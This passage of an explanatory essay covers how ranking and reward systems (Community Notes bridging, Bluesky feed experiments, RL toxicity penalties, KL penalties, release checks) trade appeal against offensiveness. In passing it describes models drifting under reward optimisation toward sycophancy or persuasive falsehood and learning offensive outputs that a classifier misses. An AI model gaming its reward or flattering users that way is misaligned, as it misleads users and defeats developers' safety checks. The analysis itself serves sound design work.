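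A developer can easily make the same mistake with a generative model by subtracting a fixed penalty from an uncapped reward. Even after the penalty, the most appealing offensive outputs can score highest. Capping the reward before applying the penalty prevents this, but it also gives a very good output and an excellent one the same reward.

Indirect evidence suggests that Facebook's protections had some effect. Merrill and Oremus describe an experiment in which the company switched off safety measures for a subset of users, who then saw more misinformation, more low-quality posts and more "sexual/shocking" content. Because the experiment covered several measures, it doesn't show how much of the difference came from demotion.

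### Requiring approval from opposing groups

Bridging means rewarding what people approve of even though they usually disagree with each other. The best-known example is Community Notes, the system X uses to attach corrections and context to posts. Volunteers write the notes and rate them as helpful or not. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core of the formula that predicts each rating:

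$$r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $r_{un}$ is user $u$'s rating of note $n$, $\mu$ is the general level of ratings, and $i_u$ is how generous this user tends to be. The product $f_u f_n$ is the part of the rating due to a match between the user's viewpoint and the note's. The remainder, $i_n$, is the note's own score, which decides whether X shows it. The system infers viewpoints from past ratings, without labels for who belongs to which side. It attributes as much of the ratings as it can to those viewpoints, so a note popular with only one side gets a low score.

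Suppose a site applied this to jokes. Its voters come from two groups, A and B, with $f_u$ equal to 1 in one and −1 in the other. Group A supplies 80% of the votes, and everyone approves of a typical joke 50% of the time.

| | Approval in group A | Approval in group B | Share of all votes | Bridging score $i_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke mocking group B | 90% | 30% | 78% | +0.10 |
| Mild joke | 70% | 70% | 70% | +0.20 |
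| Joke mocking a small third group | 85% | 85% | 85% | +0.35 |

In the first row, the formula gives 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 90% for group A and 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.3 = 30% for group B. An ordinary vote ranks that joke above the mild one because group A is so large, while bridging ranks the mild one higher. But the joke about the third group comes first by either method. Bridging protects the sides whose disagreement shows up in the data, so everyone else can still target a group too small to form a side.

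X already uses approval of this kind to shape a language model. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's own AI note writer. In June 2026 it produced 52% of the notes that raters judged helpful enough to show, while using 22% of the ratings. One of the two models behind it is a version of Grok with extra training on Community Notes data. The note writer uses best-of-n selection, with a bridged crowd instead of an ordinary one. Each model drafts up to three notes for a post, and the system keeps the one that a smaller model, trained on past ratings and outcomes, scores highest.

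Li and colleagues, who include several of the same X staff, had proposed going further. Their reward model would predict how different kinds of users would rate a note and combine the predictions into an expected $i_n$, which would serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. They warn that a model trained only on this score could settle on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style, and they suggest rewarding novelty as well. They also worry about notes that are persuasive but wrong. Several of the training experiments similarly produced falsehood in place of transgression.

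Blandness would do more damage to jokes than to factual notes. Bridging removes divisive hits, some of which are good jokes, though a dull joke that nobody enjoys would still score poorly. The success of Community Notes also comes from asking people whether a correction is helpful, and nobody has shown that bridging works as well when people are asked whether something is funny.

### Reducing the influence of extreme users

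A few very active people produce much of the hostility on social networks. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an experiment, published in *Nature*, on reducing their reach. The researchers recruited 2,000 American users of Bluesky, all Democrats or Republicans, for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. They randomly assigned each person one of three feeds. One put the newest posts first, one ranked posts by predicted engagement, and the third, called "diversified extremity", ranked posts from the most prolific users lower and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely.

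The engagement feed showed roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the newest-first feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. This supports the Twitter audit, with the advantage that the researchers wrote the algorithm and knew what it rewarded. The diversified feed consistently showed people less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more.

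William Brady, who led the study, attributes the result to limits on a small number of extreme users. But the redesigned feed also demoted toxic posts directly, which would have reduced toxicity even if every user had kept the same influence. A fourth feed that changed only the weight of prolific posters would have separated the two effects. The study also lasted only two months and took place on Bluesky, whose users lean left.

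People with the engagement feed underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. If they then vote according to what they think is normal, a feed can gradually make its voters more tolerant, and their votes will look like independent support for the content it promotes to anyone who trains on them. The experiment found no significant change in what people posted, liked or shared, so this hadn't visibly happened within eight weeks.

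Developers can easily copy the practice of giving prolific users' votes less weight when they train a model. They can cap how many votes each account contributes, so that a hundred fans of cruel jokes count as a hundred people, however often they vote. The cap won't help if most ordinary voters like the jokes too.

### Asking people what they want

When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by stated preference, hostility fell, but mainly because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side. They asked each person whether they wanted to see more tweets like the ones in a set of about 20, with "yes", "indifferent" or "no" as the answers for each tweet, and built a new feed from the ten with the best answers. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, though the drop in partisanship came largely from showing fewer tweets by the reader's political opponents. Applied to a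 chatbot, the same approach could reduce insults and increase sycophancy.

With only three possible answers, many tweets tied, and at first the researchers broke ties at random. In a variant, they favoured tied tweets that expressed no hostility toward a political opponent. This greatly reduced hostile content and avoided tilting the feed further toward the reader's own side. The variant acts only where the reader has stated no preference, so it has fewer drawbacks than most remedies. A developer could use the same rule whenever two outputs have nearly equal rewards. However, the test had a pool of only 20 tweets per person, and engagement-based ranking had selected about half of them. A platform with thousands of candidates might find polite posts from the other side that readers would welcome.

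Kim and colleagues point out that no company can ask users about every item, and that people often struggle to use the controls that platforms offer. A company that asks about a sample of items has to train a model to predict the other answers, and that model can make the same kinds of errors as any other reward model.

A platform can ask users about values instead of items. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o rated each tweet from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expressed each of 19 basic values. Users chose how much to promote or demote each value, and the system ranked their own feeds accordingly. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, participants could tell the new feed from their usual one, though less easily when they had combined many values. The new order was almost uncorrelated with the engagement ranking (an average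 rank correlation of 0.06).

However, the values a post expresses don't reliably show whether it is civil. A post can express tradition or caring while insulting people who supposedly lack them, and the list of 19 values includes dominance as well as humility. Ziv Epstein, who worked on this system and on the study of values on X, told 404 Media that feeds matched to people's values could become echo chambers, which he called "very scary and dark".

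### Penalizing toxicity during training

A developer who wants to keep training on upvotes can subtract points for toxicity. In *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) ran an early experiment that shows what the developer might give up by doing this, although they trained on toxicity and upvotes only separately. They used 4 million Reddit comments and GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards. The toxicity reward was 0 for a harmless comment, −5 for a moderately toxic one and −10 for a toxic one. A strength setting controlled how far the reward could change the model's choice of words.

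| Training | Average toxicity reward | Variety of comments (entropy) | Comments that people called toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating all comments | −3.51 | 138 | 27% |
| Imitating only harmless comments | −0.74 | 81 | 8% |
| Toxicity reward, strength 4 | −0.47 | 151 | 2% |
| Toxicity reward, strength 8 | −0.12 | 79 | – |
| Toxicity reward, strength 32 | 0.00 | 2 | 0% |

Entropy measures how unpredictable the model's replies are, and at an entropy of 2 the model was choosing among only a handful. The moderate setting produced less toxicity and more variety than filtering the training data did. Snell and colleagues explain that a model that never sees toxic comments doesn't learn what to avoid. Removing the last few toxic comments eliminated nearly all the variety. When 41 people compared sets of comments from strengths 4 and 32, they judged the strength-4 set more diverse in 282 of 289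 comparisons.

The models trained on upvotes had an average toxicity reward of −5.00, worse than the −3.51 for plain imitation. This may not be drift toward transgression, because the models' entropy was below 1. They were probably giving almost the same reply to everything, and the filter happened to label that reply moderately toxic. The model trained to avoid toxicity scored 9.07 out of 10 for predicted upvotes, compared with 4.87 for plain imitation, so harmless comments can do well with the vote predictor. That model may also have been repeating itself.

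More recent systems combine rewards. Han and colleagues trained Meta's chatbot on a mixture of rewards for hearts, helpfulness and safety. In the simplest version, the total reward is the predicted approval minus a penalty if a classifier flags the output. In the earlier example, edgy jokes start at 1% of the output, earn 1 point more than mild ones, and rise to 36% when β is 0.25. A penalty of 1 point cancels their advantage and keeps them at 1%, while a penalty of 2 points reduces them to about 0.02%.

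This assumes that the classifier catches every edgy joke. If it misses a fifth of them, those jokes keep their full advantage, and with the same 2-point penalty the edgy share still rises to about 10%. A larger penalty won't lower it further, because the remaining edgy jokes are the ones the classifier misses. In practice the model would also learn new ways of being offensive that the classifier doesn't catch. False alarms do harm too. For example, a model trained against a classifier that reacts to the word "you" would learn to stop addressing its readers.

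### Optimizing less, and on different prompts

A stronger KL penalty needs no classifier, but it penalizes good changes as well as bad ones. Suppose 10% of a model's jokes are clever, 1% are edgy, and both kinds earn 1 point more than the rest.

| β | Clever jokes after training | Edgy jokes after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 79% | 7.9% |
| 1 | 23% | 2.3% |

Raising the KL penalty weight β cuts the edgy share by 71% and the clever share by the same proportion. A developer who wants a larger clever share and a smaller edgy one has to change the reward. The penalty also does not correct a starting model that is already crude.

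Changing the training prompts is another easy way to counter the drift. Scott and Roberts found that toxicity fell more consistently when they trained on ordinary chat prompts than on Reddit threads. But users will bring heated arguments to the finished model either way, so the developer still needs to test it on some.

### Keeping appeal and acceptability apart

If a developer subtracts a penalty for offensiveness from an output's appeal score, a sufficiently popular offensive output can still rank first. An ethnic joke with an appeal of 9 and a penalty of 3 scores 6, which beats a pun with an appeal of 5. The developer can instead score acceptability separately, discard any output that fails, and then rank the rest by appeal. This excludes the ethnic joke no matter how appealing it is.

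X applies a rule like this to the AI programs that write Community Notes. Before a program can publish, at least 49 of its 50 most recent notes (98%) must pass a classifier for harassment and abuse. A separate check estimates whether raters would find the notes helpful, but doing well on it can't make up for failing the abuse check.

Two scores can also come from different people. The regulars on a joke forum can judge what is funny, while a broader panel, including people the jokes are about, judges what is acceptable. ImageReward's annotators had to weigh harm and attractiveness in a single ranking, and optimizing for the resulting score could still sexualize pictures of women. Separate scores might have prevented that, although nobody has run the comparison.

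Even with a cutoff, selection pushes outputs toward the limit. If appeal rises with edginess, the winner will tend to be the edgiest joke that passes, much as Zuckerberg said of posts and Facebook's rules. Many of the winners will then be borderline cases, where errors in the acceptability score matter most. A developer can leave a margin by making the cutoff stricter than necessary, which excludes some acceptable jokes, or have people review the winners that only just passed.

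### A release check with the power to say no

All these measures can fail without anyone noticing, so the final safeguard is a test before release. With the GPT-4o update, OpenAI let users' good ratings outweigh its testers' doubts. A useful test needs a limit set in advance, such as a rise of no more than half a percentage point in transgressive output on ordinary prompts. It also needs someone with the authority to hold the release even when the ratings are excellent.

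Facebook's experience shows how hard it is to keep to such a rule. By 2019 its data scientists had linked angry-face reactions to toxic posts, and by July of that year a proposal to reduce the value of several reactions was circulating. The company cancelled a worldwide version at the last minute. "The voice of caution won out by not trying to distinguish different reaction types," an employee later wrote. The angry face kept its value for roughly another year. A company can postpone acting on a check that is only advisory for as long as the figures look good.

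Checks also take time and money, because detecting a small rise requires thousands of labelled outputs. They cover only the faults that somebody thought to test for.

### Lost engagement

Companies have reason to hesitate because people may use the product less. The evidence suggests that any drop is modest and depends on the remedy. Facebook saw no loss of activity when it stopped counting angry faces, and Bluesky users were at least as happy with the diversified feed. Hiding toxic posts, however, cut active time on Facebook by 9%. This may be because changing the weights mostly swaps one engaging post for another, while hiding posts removes things people were reading.

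These are averages over short periods. A site whose users came for cruelty would presumably lose many of them, and a company might reasonably accept that loss. Nobody has published comparable figures for a chatbot that stopped telling edgy jokes.

### Satire and justified anger

Anger and mockery are sometimes the right response, and most of the remedies don't distinguish those cases from the rest. In Facebook's debate over the angry-face reaction, one employee called anger a "core human emotion", and another argued that posts that provoke it might be essential to protest movements against corrupt regimes. The company's researchers also found that the "haha" reaction was more common on toxic posts and misinformation. If Facebook had stopped counting it for that reason, comedy would have lost reach along with the abuse.

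Live video posed the same problem. Facebook had let it count for up to 600 times its normal value, then cut the maximum to 60 times after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021. Live video had also been important in the racial justice protests of 2020, and a limit on the format applies to video of protests and riots alike.

Better labels would reduce the damage. A classifier trained to distinguish attacks on people for who they are from criticism of what they have done would spare most protest and much satire. A team can measure the loss by collecting satire and angry complaints that several groups of readers consider fair, and checking how many each new version of the filter rejects. Irony will still cause errors, because a satirist imitating a bigot uses the bigot's words.

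### Majorities and minorities

Rules meant to protect minorities can silence them. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite reports from minority users that platforms took down their posts about racism, including ones that repeated the abuse they had received, because moderators mistook them for hate speech. Reward models have a related bias. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that they match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and can systematically reward harmful stereotypes, and that prompting them to take a particular group's perspective doesn't fix the problem. A developer who uses such a model to judge what is acceptable applies some groups' standards to everyone.

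Giving the targets of a joke a veto would solve the problem of the third group in the bridging example, but it would also let a church block any joke about its finances, or a political party any joke about its leader. One compromise is to give extra weight to people mocked for something they can't change and no extra weight to institutions, but the developer would have to make that moral judgement rather than leave it to votes.

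### Who sets the line

Companies now mostly draw the line themselves, often in private. Facebook told the news site Mashable in 2017 that reactions counted "a little more than likes", when they counted five times as much. X, by contrast, publishes both the algorithm and the ratings for Community Notes, so outsiders can check whether the system favours one side. But Facebook has said that publishing its weights would help people manipulate its system, and its users had already worked out that a comment consisting of a single full stop could raise a post's rank.

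Letting people choose for themselves avoids imposing one standard, and suits cases where only the user is affected. An adult who wants crude jokes in a private chat harms nobody. The argument is weaker when the output insults someone else or shows them undressed, because that person had no say in the settings. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also acknowledge that a company or government could use the same controls to force its own values on everybody. A system that lowers the rank of insults could do the same to dissent if its classifier were trained to detect it.
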